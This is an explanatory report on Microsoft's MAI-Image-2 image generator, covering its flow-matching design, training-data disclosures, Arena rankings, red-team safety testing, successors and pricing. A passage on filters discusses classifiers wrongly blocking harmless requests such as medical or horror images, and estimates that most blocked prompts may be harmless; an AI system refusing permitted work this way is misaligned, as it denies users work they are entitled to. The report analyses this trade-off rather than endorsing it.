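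$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2\right]$$

Suppose one color value of a pixel, on a scale from -1 (dark) to 1 (bright), is 0.8 in the image and -0.4 in the noise, and *t* is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (-0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8, or -0.1. The correct direction is 0.8 - (-0.4), or 1.2. If the network predicts 1.0, its squared error for this value is 0.04.

For this value, the network receives only the -0.1 and the time, which are not enough to predict the direction well. Noise of 0.2 and an image value of -1 would also give -0.1 at the same moment, but the correct direction would then be -1.2. If the two cases were equally likely, the best prediction would be their average, zero. The rest of the picture usually shows which direction is correct. If the surrounding pixels are starting to look like a bright sky, this one is probably getting brighter too. The developers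 also give the network a caption describing each training image, which helps it predict the direction.

The ideal prediction is therefore an average over all the images that could be hidden in a noisy mixture. Nobody can calculate that average directly, because that would require knowing how likely every possible image is. Lipman and colleagues proved that training on one known image at a time changes the network, on average, in exactly the same way as training on the unknown average would.

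### Following the direction

When a customer asks for a new picture, there is no finished image to aim at. The software generates random noise, the network predicts a direction, and the software moves every number a short distance that way. It then repeats the process from the new position. With *Δ* as the size of the step and *c* as the prompt, each step is:

$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta \cdot v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

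The table follows the same color value through four steps of 0.25. The predicted directions are invented.

| Step | Value before | Predicted direction | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.4 | 0.8 | -0.2 |
| 2 | -0.2 | 1.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.75 |

The prediction changes along the way because the picture becomes clearer. A network trained only on straight lines often learns curved routes, because many lines pass through the same point (*The Curse of Conditions*, 2025). Large steps stray from a curved route and can spoil the result, while small steps follow it more closely, but the whole network has to run for each one. Straighter routes need fewer steps, according to *StocBench* (2026), which uses flow matching to model random processes.

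Suleyman claimed in April that Microsoft had doubled the speed of its image generation. The company could have done this by halving the number of steps, which would roughly halve the time per picture, but it has not published how many steps MAI-Image-2 takes.

The prompt influences every step. If it describes a lighthouse at dusk, the network predicts directions that lead toward pictures with similar captions. Two customers who enter the same prompt normally get different lighthouses because each image starts from different noise.

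Many image generators also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. They predict one direction with the prompt and one without it, then move further along the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

If the model predicts 1.2 for a pixel with the prompt and 0.9 without it, a weight *w* of 3 gives 1.8. A high weight makes pictures match the prompt more closely but less varied and sometimes garish. Microsoft has not said whether MAI-Image-2 uses such a weight.

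### What Microsoft has disclosed about the design

Microsoft AI writes in the model card that MAI-Image-2 combines a "flow-matching loss" with "diffusion inference", but does not specify which path the mixtures follow during training. This leaves some doubt about the formulas above, because flow matching also works with the curved paths of older diffusion models. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes the standard diffusion path as a special case of flow matching.

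On one common diffusion path, the image has a weight of *α* and the noise has a weight of √(1 - *α*²). Suppose a pixel's noise value is 0.6 and its image value is 0.8. When *α* is 0.8, the mixture is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.0. This is above the pixel's final value, so it has to fall back to 0.8. On a straight path, it would have stayed between 0.6 and 0.8.

Lipman and colleagues observed this overshooting in their experiments. With straight paths, their models trained faster, generated images faster and got better results on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, at sizes such as 128 by 128 pixels. A straight path is therefore a sensible guess for a model built in 2026. Microsoft also hasn't said whether the network works on pixels or, like many large image generators, on a compressed version of the image that a second network expands at the end.

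MAI-Image-2 has between 10 and 50 billion non-embedding parameters, a count that leaves out the tables for converting tokens into numbers. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 20 to 100 gigabytes, so the model might fit on one data center GPU or need two. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a single figure, 20 billion, for the next version. MAI-Image-2 may be about the same size, but Microsoft says it rebuilt the later model "from the ground up", so the size may have changed.

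| | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 19 March 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Non-embedding parameters | 10–50 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Input | Text, up to 32,000 tokens | Text (same limit) and images | Text (same limit) and images |
| Largest picture | 1024 × 1024 pixels | Same area, in other shapes too | 1536 × 1536 pixels or the same area |
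| Training | January–March 2026 | From 17 April, unfinished at release | 17 April–22 July 2026 |

Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Image-2 is dated 18 March, so training lasted eleven weeks at most. Version 2.6 was probably a continuation of 2.5, since Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) gives the same first day of training as for 2.5. Microsoft announced another successor, MAI-Image-2.7, at its Ignite conference on 17 November, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026).

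In Microsoft's Foundry catalog entry, *MAI Image 2*, the fields for architecture and training contain only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information," although Microsoft is the provider. A developer choosing a model in Foundry could easily miss what Microsoft has disclosed about MAI-Image-2 elsewhere.

### What was in the training data?

The main source on the training data is the *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026), a form Microsoft published the day the model first appeared.

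| Source | What Microsoft disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Text and images from Wikipedia | The names of any others |
| Licensed collections | Images, under agreements with rightsholders | The rightsholders |
| Other private collections | Images and synthetic captions, mainly of objects, scenes and people | The suppliers, because of confidentiality terms |
| Web pages | Images and their descriptions, collected by Bingbot from February 2024 to January 2026 | The websites |
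| Machine-written captions | About 1,000 by OpenAI's GPT-4o, given as an example | The other captioning models |
| Rendered scenes | Pictures containing words, such as billboards | How many there were |

Microsoft does not say how much of the data came from each source, so the same summary could describe a model trained mostly on licensed photographs or one trained almost entirely on web pages.

The total sizes are also vague. "More than 1 billion images" is the highest of three options on the form, so the true number could be 1.1 billion or 20 billion. For text, Microsoft chose a range from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If every image has a caption, as the model card implies, the true number must be above the low end of that range, because a billion captions of only ten tokens each would total 10 billion tokens.

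#### Captions and spelling

Web images often come with alt text, a short description that website owners add for blind visitors and search engines. It can be as unhelpful as "IMG_2041" or "our summer sale". The network can learn what "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall" looks like only if captions mention the bicycle, the wall and their positions, so Microsoft had other AI models write new captions for many images.

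All the text is in English, although Microsoft lists Japan, Germany, Russia, China and Brazil among the countries whose websites feature prominently in the crawl. Microsoft presumably discarded, translated or replaced the captions in other languages. The model has probably learned what a Japanese street looks like, but customers may get better results by describing one in English.

Image generators often misspell the words on signs and labels, and the caption of a street photograph rarely gives the exact wording of every sign. To address this, Microsoft's staff made scenes in 3D software and put words on objects such as billboards, so they knew exactly which letters each picture contained.

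#### User data and pictures of people

Microsoft answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on data from users' interactions with the model or with its other products, so a picture someone generated in Copilot should not be in the data. Microsoft also wrote that the crawl leaned toward "a handful of large social platforms and hosts", and that the company paid special attention to portraits and full-body pictures of people. A family photograph on a public social network page could therefore be in the data.

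### Why Microsoft used a European form

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Microsoft's summary copies the form's numbered sections and adds a few questions.

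Since 2 August 2025, companies have had to publish the summary for a new model by the date they put it on the EU market. In March, Microsoft gave that date as "Coming soon", so it published this summary earlier than it had to.

The Commission wants the summaries to help people use their existing rights. A photographer might want to know whether a company copied her website, and a person in a photograph might have rights under data protection law. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, so the form asks for broad size ranges and doesn't require companies to name the partners that licensed data to them. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes that compromise. Open Future had proposed its own blueprint for the form and wanted exact figures for the size and composition of each dataset.

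Microsoft was therefore not required to disclose some of what it left out. It also disclosed more than it had to by listing GPT-4o in the form's synthetic data section, because the form does not count machine-written captions as synthetic data.

The missing list of websites is harder to excuse. The form requires the domain names, such as "example.com", in the top 10% by amount of content, and suggests attaching the list as a file. Microsoft instead described a blend of image hosts, blogging and social platforms, online shops and regional portals. Its best defense is that the Commission's notice describes the required answer as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", which sounds like a paragraph of prose, though a footnote also specifies a list.

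The form asks companies to name every public collection that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. Microsoft named only Wikipedia, so either each of the others was below that limit or the answer is incomplete.

### How could a website opt out?

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Copyright owners can exclude their works from it by reserving their rights. Microsoft has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits it to respecting these reservations.

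The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Microsoft wrote that Bingbot obeys these files and that the company also filtered the crawled data by "point-in-time robots.txt when accessed for training". This seems to mean that Microsoft checked the files again when it took pages from its archive to train the model. If so, a website that Bingbot visited in 2024 could still have kept its pictures out by changing its file in 2025. A change after March 2026 would have been too late for MAI-Image-2, because deleting a picture from the archive does not remove its effect on a finished model.

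Bingbot collects pages for both Bing's search engine and AI training, so a site that blocks it in robots.txt risks disappearing from Bing's search results. To stay in search but out of training, the site's owner has to add tags to the code of each page, and Microsoft says it respects these too. For instructions, the company links to a September 2023 post about Bing Chat. An illustrator would have to find that post and work out that the same tags apply to an image generator trained in 2026.

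Microsoft's explanation wrongly describes robots.txt as text files in the header of web pages, which could confuse such a reader. Robots.txt is a separate file for a whole site, and the tags go in the header.

Opt-outs also apply to websites rather than individual pictures. Someone who posts photographs on a social network cannot edit that network's robots.txt, and an artist who blocks crawlers on her own site cannot block them from copies on other people's blogs. This is a serious limitation for a dataset that leans toward large social platforms.

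Microsoft also excluded pages behind paywalls or passwords and the websites on a US government list of piracy markets. It removed duplicates and screened images for quality and safety.

### How good is the summary?

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the document in July 2026. Its assessment, *MAI-Image-2* (2026), gives the document 70% (C+) for transparency and 46% (D+) for usefulness. The transparency score was lowest for public collections, at 30%. The usefulness score for the crawled data was 40%.

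The grades mostly measure how well Microsoft filled in the form. The section on private collections got 100% for usefulness, although it doesn't disclose whose pictures Microsoft bought. The lab's method comes from Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), who wrote before any major provider had published a summary. By August, the lab had found 39 summaries and believed 20 more were missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It gave most of them about a C for transparency, slightly worse than Microsoft's grade. No company had named the specific websites it crawled.

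Microsoft was therefore about as open as its competitors, perhaps slightly more. That doesn't help a photographer who wants to know whether her work is in the data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer such questions on request. In its summary, Microsoft gives an email address for AI Act requests but doesn't say whether it will check a particular website.

Microsoft also gives little detail about copyright. It says that the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and refers readers to the section on private collections. Most of the recent photographs on the web are protected too, because copyright usually begins when someone takes the picture. Microsoft writes that it filtered the crawl "as described in Section 3.2", but that section is one sentence, in which Microsoft says it follows applicable laws and best practices to avoid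 or remove illegal content.

### Is the data "clean" and "traceable"?

In June 2026, Microsoft began to use its training data as a selling point. At its Build conference, Suleyman said a new model had an "enterprise-grade, clean, and commercially licensed data lineage". Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* applies the quotation to MAI-Image-1, apparently by mistake. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch* links it to MAI-Thinking-1, a text model.

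Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, first wondered whether Microsoft had avoided "an unlicensed dump of the web". After reading the technical paper on MAI-Thinking-1, he concluded that it had not. Microsoft had crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion after filtering. It also used 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose terms grant no rights to the content, according to the newsletter article *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

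The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* was harsher, comparing the opt-out system to treating an unlocked door as consent to a break-in. It assumed that Microsoft was relying on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, and noted that courts had not settled whether the rule covers AI training.

These critics were writing about text models, but Suleyman's claims on Microsoft's website also covered the image model released that day, MAI-Image-2.5. In a copy of his post from 4 June, he writes that Microsoft built all seven new models "with zero distillation", meaning without training them on the output of other companies' models. He also calls the company's datasets "clean and appropriately licensed".

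By 8 June, Suleyman had removed the phrase "zero distillation" from the post, although it still says that Microsoft does not distill from other labs. He had also added that the datasets are "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" and kept the earlier wording about licenses. He had changed "We train from scratch" to "We train our reasoning models from scratch", which leaves out the image models. Microsoft gave no reason for the changes and does not seem to have answered the critics directly. The nearest thing to a reply is the technical paper, which emphasizes that Microsoft's crawler obeys robots.txt and similar controls.

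Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) lists the same kinds of sources as the summary for MAI-Image-2, but the crawl for the newer model continued until May 2026. Much of the text is identical, including a stray reference to "training 2". The same copyright questions apply to both models, even though Microsoft used the word "traceable" only after MAI-Image-2 had been on sale for two months.

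"Clean" is defensible if it means that Microsoft filtered out piracy sites, paywalled pages and websites that had opted out. "Traceable" may be true inside the company, which could have kept the web address of every image, but outsiders can trace almost nothing. "Appropriately licensed" is the hardest to accept, since Microsoft describes no licenses for the images it crawled. The phrase is accurate only if images from public web pages need no license.

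The GPT-4o captions are a smaller problem for the claim about distillation. About 1,000 captions for more than a billion images is less than one in a million, and captioning pictures is different from training a model to imitate another image generator. But Microsoft named GPT-4o only as an example, so other outside models may have written many more captions.

Microsoft put MAI-Image-2.6 on the EU market on 4 September 2026, a month after the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) again describes the top 10% of websites without naming any. The AI Office can order corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does not check individual works, so even with a complete list of websites, photographers would still have to find out for themselves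 which of their pictures Microsoft had used.

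## How good and how safe was MAI-Image-2 in tests?

When MAI-Image-2 appeared in March 2026, it was clearly better than Microsoft's previous image generator but clearly behind the best models from Google and OpenAI. Most of the evidence for this comes from votes on Arena. There is much less evidence on safety, because Microsoft described its safety tests but published no figures from them.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

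A visitor to Arena types a prompt, two anonymous models each make a picture from it, and the visitor picks the better one. A single vote shows only that one model beat another on one prompt, so Arena combines a very large number of votes into a ranking.

It does this with a Bradley-Terry model, as Artificial Analysis does for synthetic voices. The formula that predicts wins from the gap between two scores also works in reverse. If model A wins a share *p* of its contests with model B, the gap between their scores is:

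$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes, which gives a gap of 100 points, and B beats C equally often. A should then be 200 points ahead of C and beat it 76% of the time. If voters actually prefer A to C only 70% of the time, no three scores fit all the votes exactly. The software therefore looks for the scores that make the actual votes as probable as possible:

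$$\max_{R} \sum_{\text{votes}} \log P(\text{winner beats loser})$$

This lets Arena rank models that have rarely or never been compared directly. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every score would not change the predictions.

Microsoft AI's model card gives MAI-Image-2 an overall score of 1190 ± 8, compared with 1093 ± 4 for its October 2025 predecessor, MAI-Image-1. The 97-point gap implies that people would prefer the newer model's picture about 64% of the time, a solid improvement.

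### Did the scores come from Arena or from Microsoft's own raters?

The card also has scores for seven kinds of picture. The last two columns below follow from the scores.

| Category | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-1 | Gap | Predicted wins for MAI-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 1186 ± 12 | 1069 ± 5 | 117 | 66% |
| Product, branding and commercial design | 1191 ± 11 | 1085 ± 5 | 106 | 65% |
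| Portraits | 1201 ± 17 | 1095 ± 6 | 106 | 65% |
| Photorealistic and cinematic | 1201 ± 12 | 1104 ± 5 | 97 | 64% |
| 3D imaging and modeling | 1184 ± 22 | 1096 ± 8 | 88 | 62% |
| Art | 1191 ± 18 | 1104 ± 7 | 87 | 62% |
| Cartoon, anime and fantasy | 1186 ± 14 | 1100 ± 5 | 86 | 62% |

The scores in the card almost certainly come from Arena, although Microsoft's descriptions suggest an in-house test. In the card, Microsoft AI doesn't mention Arena and credits the scores to "human raters" who judged how well each picture matched the prompt and how attractive it was. In the Foundry catalog, Microsoft lists the source of the same scores as "Microsoft AI".

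The best evidence is a chart that Microsoft published in May and The Decoder reproduced in *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 pulls even with Google's Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks*. The chart, titled "Arena Model Rankings – Text to Image", compares three MAI image models in eight categories, the same number as in the card if the overall score counts as one. The scale matches too. LLMReference, a site that tracks AI models, lists an Arena score of 1183 for MAI-Image-2 in October. The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, so an in-house test would be unlikely to come so close.

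The margins of error also fit. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* reproduces Arena's ranking from February 2026, in which a model with a margin of ±4 had about 47,000 votes. MAI-Image-1 has the same margin, so it probably had a similar number of votes, and a private panel of that size would be expensive. The wider margin for MAI-Image-2 suggests it had fewer than 10,000 votes, which is plausible for a model that Microsoft was about to release.

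Microsoft AI wrote that MAI-Image-2 did "particularly well" at photorealistic pictures. The table supports this only weakly, because the photorealism score is 11 points above the overall score and has a margin of 12. The gain over MAI-Image-1 was largest for lettering, partly because lettering was the older model's weakest category. Microsoft AI also wrote that MAI-Image-2 matched or beat "comparable models", but the only other model in the table is MAI-Image-1.

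### Third among developers, probably fifth among models

In its March announcement, Microsoft AI described MAI-Image-2 as the "#3 model family" on Arena and said it put Microsoft among the top three text-to-image labs. A ranking of families counts only each developer's best entry, so three Google models ahead of Microsoft's would take up only one place.

Some news reports left out this distinction. Neowin's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 cracks the top 3, challenging Google and OpenAI* (2026) quoted Suleyman's "#3 family" but then said that the model itself ranked third. The Next Web's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline.

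MAI-Image-2 probably ranked fifth among individual models in March. The table below combines OpenEnvision Lab's February scores with two from CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*, an undated copy that seems to be from the spring. Another model could have entered the ranking between those dates.

| Model | Developer | Arena score | Predicted wins against MAI-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) | Google | 1266 | 61% |
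| GPT Image 1.5 High Fidelity | OpenAI | 1244 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image 2K | Google | 1237 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | Google | 1233 | 56% |
| MAI-Image-2 | Microsoft | 1190 | – |
| Grok Imagine | xAI | 1174 | 48% |
| FLUX.2 Max | Black Forest Labs | 1169 | 47% |

Microsoft was 54 points behind OpenAI in second place but only 16 ahead of xAI in fourth. Its claim of third place was accurate but made it sound closer to the leaders than it was. The Decoder's *Microsoft's superintelligence team ships MAI-Image-2, a text-to-image generator* noted that the model trailed the two leaders "by a significant margin". Windows Central's *Microsoft's latest AI image generator aims for accuracy over hype* called it "a bit funny" that Microsoft boasted of ranking below both rivals. The result was still a big improvement on MAI-Image-1, which had entered the ranking in ninth place five months earlier.

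By 26 October, MAI-Image-2 had fallen to 23rd of 82 models, with more than 51,000 votes, according to LLMReference. Its score had dropped only about seven points since March, so nearly all of the fall in rank came from better models overtaking it.

### What the votes leave out

Arena's scores measure which pictures people like. CodeSOTA points out that a model can do better with voters than on technical measures of image quality because people prefer its style. A voter may also choose the more striking of two posters and miss a misspelled word in the small print, which would matter to the company paying for the poster.

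Arena's users write the prompts, which range from photography to concept art. A furniture shop, by contrast, might need 500 pictures with the same lighting and background. A vote on a single picture doesn't measure that kind of consistency, or speed, price and safety.

Early comments from customers add only weak evidence. Moneypenny's launch post quotes the chief creative officer of the marketing group WPP calling MAI-Image-2 "a genuine game-changer", but WPP was an early partner and Microsoft chose which comments to publish. Windows Central wrote more cautiously that the model "seems to be capable" of realistic images. The Decoder said the model handled lettering reliably, but illustrated this with Microsoft's sample posters.

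Microsoft was more critical of MAI-Image-2 when it promoted a newer model in May. It promised "major improvements" over MAI-Image-2 in stylized illustration, commercial images and lettering, which had been one of the main selling points in March.

#### Missing features and usage limits

The most obvious missing feature was editing. The model accepted only text, so a customer who wanted to change only the color of a chair in a picture had to change the prompt and generate a new picture, in which the rest of the room could change too.

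The model card also limits images to 1024 by 1024 pixels, but Microsoft's June documentation, which still listed MAI-Image-2, allows other shapes with the same total area if each side is at least 768 pixels. The widest possible picture is 1365 by 768, which fits a widescreen slide. It would look slightly soft on a full HD screen, which has about twice as many pixels.

Foundry also limited customers to nine MAI-Image-2 pictures a minute on the lowest paid tier and 90 on the highest. Nine a minute is plenty for a designer, but an online shop that wanted 100,000 product pictures would have needed almost eight days on the lowest tier or about 19 hours on the highest. In June, the limits for MAI-Image-2.5, the successor model, were lower, at two to 12 requests a minute.

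### Was it twice as fast?

Suleyman based his April claim that Microsoft could generate images at least twice as fast on requests from actual Foundry and Copilot users. These requests include the long prompts and busy periods that a laboratory test might leave out, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of a new model because the hardware, image size and number of users can change at the same time. The Next Web reported in March that Microsoft had just started using a cluster of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, though nothing indicates that MAI-Image-2 ran on it.

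Microsoft also didn't say how many seconds the model takes to generate an image. Doubling the speed could mean a drop from 20 seconds to 10 or from four to two, and only the second would feel quick in a conversation with Copilot. The Foundry data presumably came from a few early customers such as WPP, because Microsoft opened the model to all developers on Foundry only on the day it made the claim.

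#### A cheaper version after 12 days

Microsoft described its test conditions better when it released MAI-Image-2e, a version of the model, on 14 April. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* (2026), MAI-Image-2e was 22% faster than MAI-Image-2, four times as efficient and about 41% cheaper.

The 22% refers to how long a customer waits for a picture. Efficiency here means how many pictures one GPU can make in a given time, which Microsoft measured on Nvidia's H100 chips at 1024 by 1024 pixels. If a GPU made 100 pictures an hour with MAI-Image-2, it would make 400 with MAI-Image-2e, because it could work on more of them at once. A customer who makes one picture at a time would notice only the shorter wait.

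Microsoft also claimed that MAI-Image-2e was 40% faster on average than other leading models. This comparison is less reliable because Microsoft ran its own and OpenAI's models through Foundry but Google's through Google's service, and differences between the services could affect the times. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's model at the "High" setting and included one Google entry with high reasoning. These slow settings raise the average time used for comparison.

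No published test shows how much image quality customers gave up for the speed of MAI-Image-2-Efficient. The quality and safety sections of Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2e (Efficient) Model Card* (2026) refer readers to the card for MAI-Image-2. Microsoft did acknowledge that the pictures looked different, with sharp, defined lines in the new version and smoother contrast in the original (Moneypenny, 2026, *Introducing MAI-Image-2-Efficient*).

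Microsoft's advice on choosing between the two models was also inconsistent. On the same day, Moneypenny recommended MAI-Image-2e for illustration and animation, while Microsoft AI recommended MAI-Image-2 for anime and illustration. Microsoft AI also advertised "no waitlist, no preview", but Moneypenny and the model card describe the release as a public preview.

### How did Microsoft test for harmful pictures?

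Microsoft AI said it aimed to reduce violent, gory, sexual and other harmful images, even when a user asks for them. It used two main protections. The first was filtering the training data, since a model trained on few gory pictures is usually worse at making them. Filtering cannot remove every risk, because a model can combine harmless elements, such as a real politician's face and a prison cell, into a harmful image.

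The second layer was content classifiers, separate programs that look for forbidden material. A classifier can check the prompt before the model starts or the picture before the user sees it. Checking the picture is useful because an innocent-looking prompt can produce a harmful result, and users can disguise their requests with misspellings or roundabout descriptions.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, then tried to get past these protections. According to the model card for MAI-Image-2, the team:

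- planned attacks in eight categories of harm, with help from experts in those areas
- used methods that ranged from simple requests to advanced attacks
- tested the model before the developers added protections and again afterward
- reported each weakness to the developers and retested the model after they had changed it

This procedure is sensible because testing before and after the protections are added shows whether they make a difference, and repeated rounds can reveal a fix that stops one wording but not another. Microsoft AI wrote that the number of findings fell "significantly" and that the remaining ones generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce.

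Without counts, "significantly" is hard to interpret, since it could describe a fall from 200 findings to 20 or from 10 to three. Microsoft AI does not define a finding, name the eight categories or give the number of attacks. It also does not report how serious the remaining problems were, which matters because one way to produce sexual images of a real person would be more worrying than ten ways to produce a bloody cartoon.

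Microsoft AI also writes in the card that it describes evaluations of "specific content areas" further down and that the results were similar to those of comparable models. But the rest of the card contains no results by content area, and Microsoft AI does not name the other models.

The tests focused on the safeguards in Microsoft's own products, beginning with the Playground. Once the model was on Foundry, developers could build it into apps that Microsoft had not tested. Microsoft's documentation advises developers to add safeguards suited to their use, but the model's Foundry catalog entry, last updated in May, includes no safety evaluations.

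#### Can a filter be too strict?

Users of image generators often complain about filters that block harmless requests. A horror film poster may need blood, a medical textbook may need a picture of a wound, and an art teacher may want a nude in the style of Rubens. Some of these requests conflict with Microsoft AI's stated aim, so refusing them may be deliberate, while other refusals are classifier errors.

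A fairly accurate filter can still annoy many people by blocking harmless prompts. Suppose 1% of a million prompts are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It would block 9,500 harmful prompts and 19,800 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked prompts would be harmless.

Complaints about strictness therefore don't show that a filter is effective. The same filter would let 500 harmful prompts through, and a skilled attacker would concentrate on finding them. Judging the balance requires knowing what share of harmful requests get past the filter and what share of harmless ones it blocks, and Microsoft published neither figure for MAI-Image-2.

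Microsoft did not publish safety figures for the later models either. Its card for MAI-Image-2.6 describes safety as "broadly consistent" with the previous version. Safety had become a more serious question because MAI-Image-2.5 and later versions can edit photographs. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* promotes the model's ability to keep a face recognizable when pose and expression change. This is useful for editing family photos, but also for making fake pictures of real people. Microsoft filters both prompts and output images for MAI-Image-2.5, and lists impersonation as an out-of-scope use for version 2.6.

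### The successors

Microsoft released three numbered successors in less than six months and moved up the rankings with them.

| Model | Date | Best ranking Microsoft reported | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2 | 19 March | Third family on Arena | – |
| MAI-Image-2e | 14 April | None | Faster and cheaper |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 26 May on Arena, 2 June for developers | Second on Arena for editing | Editing of existing pictures |
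| MAI-Image-2.6 | 10 August on Arena, 4 September for developers | First on Artificial Analysis for editing | Larger pictures, several reference images, information from the web |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | 17 November | First on Artificial Analysis for editing | Better editing |

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) reported third place for text-to-image generation, the same rank as in March, but without the earlier qualifier "family". The quality had improved more than the unchanged rank suggests. The Decoder described the model as level with Google's Nano Banana 2 but still clearly behind OpenAI's new Image-2. In July, Microsoft AI added a Pro version for work where quality matters most.

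Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that version 2.6 scored 79 points higher than version 2.5, enough to win about 61% of contests between them, and 91 points higher on lettering. If version 2.5 really was level with Google's model, and Google's score had not changed much since spring, version 2.6 was about 155 points above MAI-Image-2. People would then prefer version 2.6's pictures to MAI-Image-2's about 71% of the time. Version 2.6 came out less than five months after MAI-Image-2.

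Artificial Analysis runs a separate ranking based on its own blind votes. Version 2.6 ranked second there for text-to-image and first for editing when Microsoft opened it to developers, according to Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026). A later copy of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* places it fifth with 1148 points, behind one model from SpaceXAI and three from OpenAI, two of which came out in September. The leader had 1195 points and would win about 57% of its contests with Microsoft's model.

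Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced version 2.7. MAI-Image-2 could not edit images, but Microsoft AI reports on its product page that version 2.7 ranked first for image editing on Artificial Analysis at launch, 65 points above version 2.6 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 models.

### When did Microsoft retire MAI-Image-2?

Microsoft withdrew MAI-Image-2 in the summer of 2026, probably on 15 August. LLMReference gives that date for the model, and its *MAI-Image-2e on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) gives the same date for the cheaper version.

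Microsoft's own pages are consistent with the date but do not give it. An undated copy of its retirement schedule, apparently from mid-May, had no entry for any MAI image model. Its June documentation still listed both models, as previews. By 4 September, the list of available image models from Microsoft (2026) started with version 2.5 and no longer included either older model.

If the 15 August date is right, developers could use MAI-Image-2 through Foundry for about four and a half months after the April launch, and the model apparently never left public preview. Microsoft promises at least 30 days' notice before it retires a preview model, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* (2026). A company that had matched its advertising to the look of MAI-Image-2's images could have had as little as a month to adapt its prompts to another model.

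Moving to version 2.5 would have helped only briefly, since LLMReference's *MAI-Image-2.5 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that the model retired on 1 October. Version 2.6 may last longer. Microsoft (2026) made it generally available on 27 October, and KBY Technologies reports that models at that stage get at least 60 days' notice of retirement.

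## Were the models cheaper than those of Google and OpenAI?

At launch, MAI-Transcribe-1 cost the same as OpenAI's main transcription model, and MAI-Voice-1 cost more than the standard voices from OpenAI and Google. MAI-Image-2 was cheaper than the models that ranked above it but cost more than a budget model from Google. Microsoft's claim to be "cheaper than our competitors" was strongest in September 2026, when it released a transcription model at less than a third of MAI-Transcribe-1's April price.

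### What three typical jobs cost

Microsoft charged for transcription by the hour, for speech by the character and for images by the token, so its prices were easier to compare with other companies' for a specific job. Transcribing 1,000 hours of recorded calls with MAI-Transcribe-1 cost $360, at $0.36 per hour. Having MAI-Voice-1 read a 500,000-character audiobook cost $11, at $22 per million characters.

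The price of a picture takes more work. MAI-Image-2 cost $5 per million tokens of prompt and $33 per million tokens of image, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't say how many tokens an image uses. Ganguly, in *Generate Images with MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2e*, estimates about 1,056 for a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels and 75 for a typical prompt. The cost of 1,000 pictures in dollars is then:

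$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}056 \times 33 + 75 \times 5}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 35$$

Ganguly marks the token count as approximate and may have taken it from OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5* lists a square, medium-quality picture at $0.034 and a million tokens at $32, which implies almost the same count. The count can't be far off, though, because fal's *microsoft/mai-image-2.5*, a reseller's listing for the next version, gives 1,024 tokens per picture, which would make the total about $34.

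The prompt normally accounts for about 1% of the cost of generating an image. A prompt of the maximum length, 32,000 tokens, would cost $0.16, more than four times as much as the image itself.

### What competitors charged in April 2026

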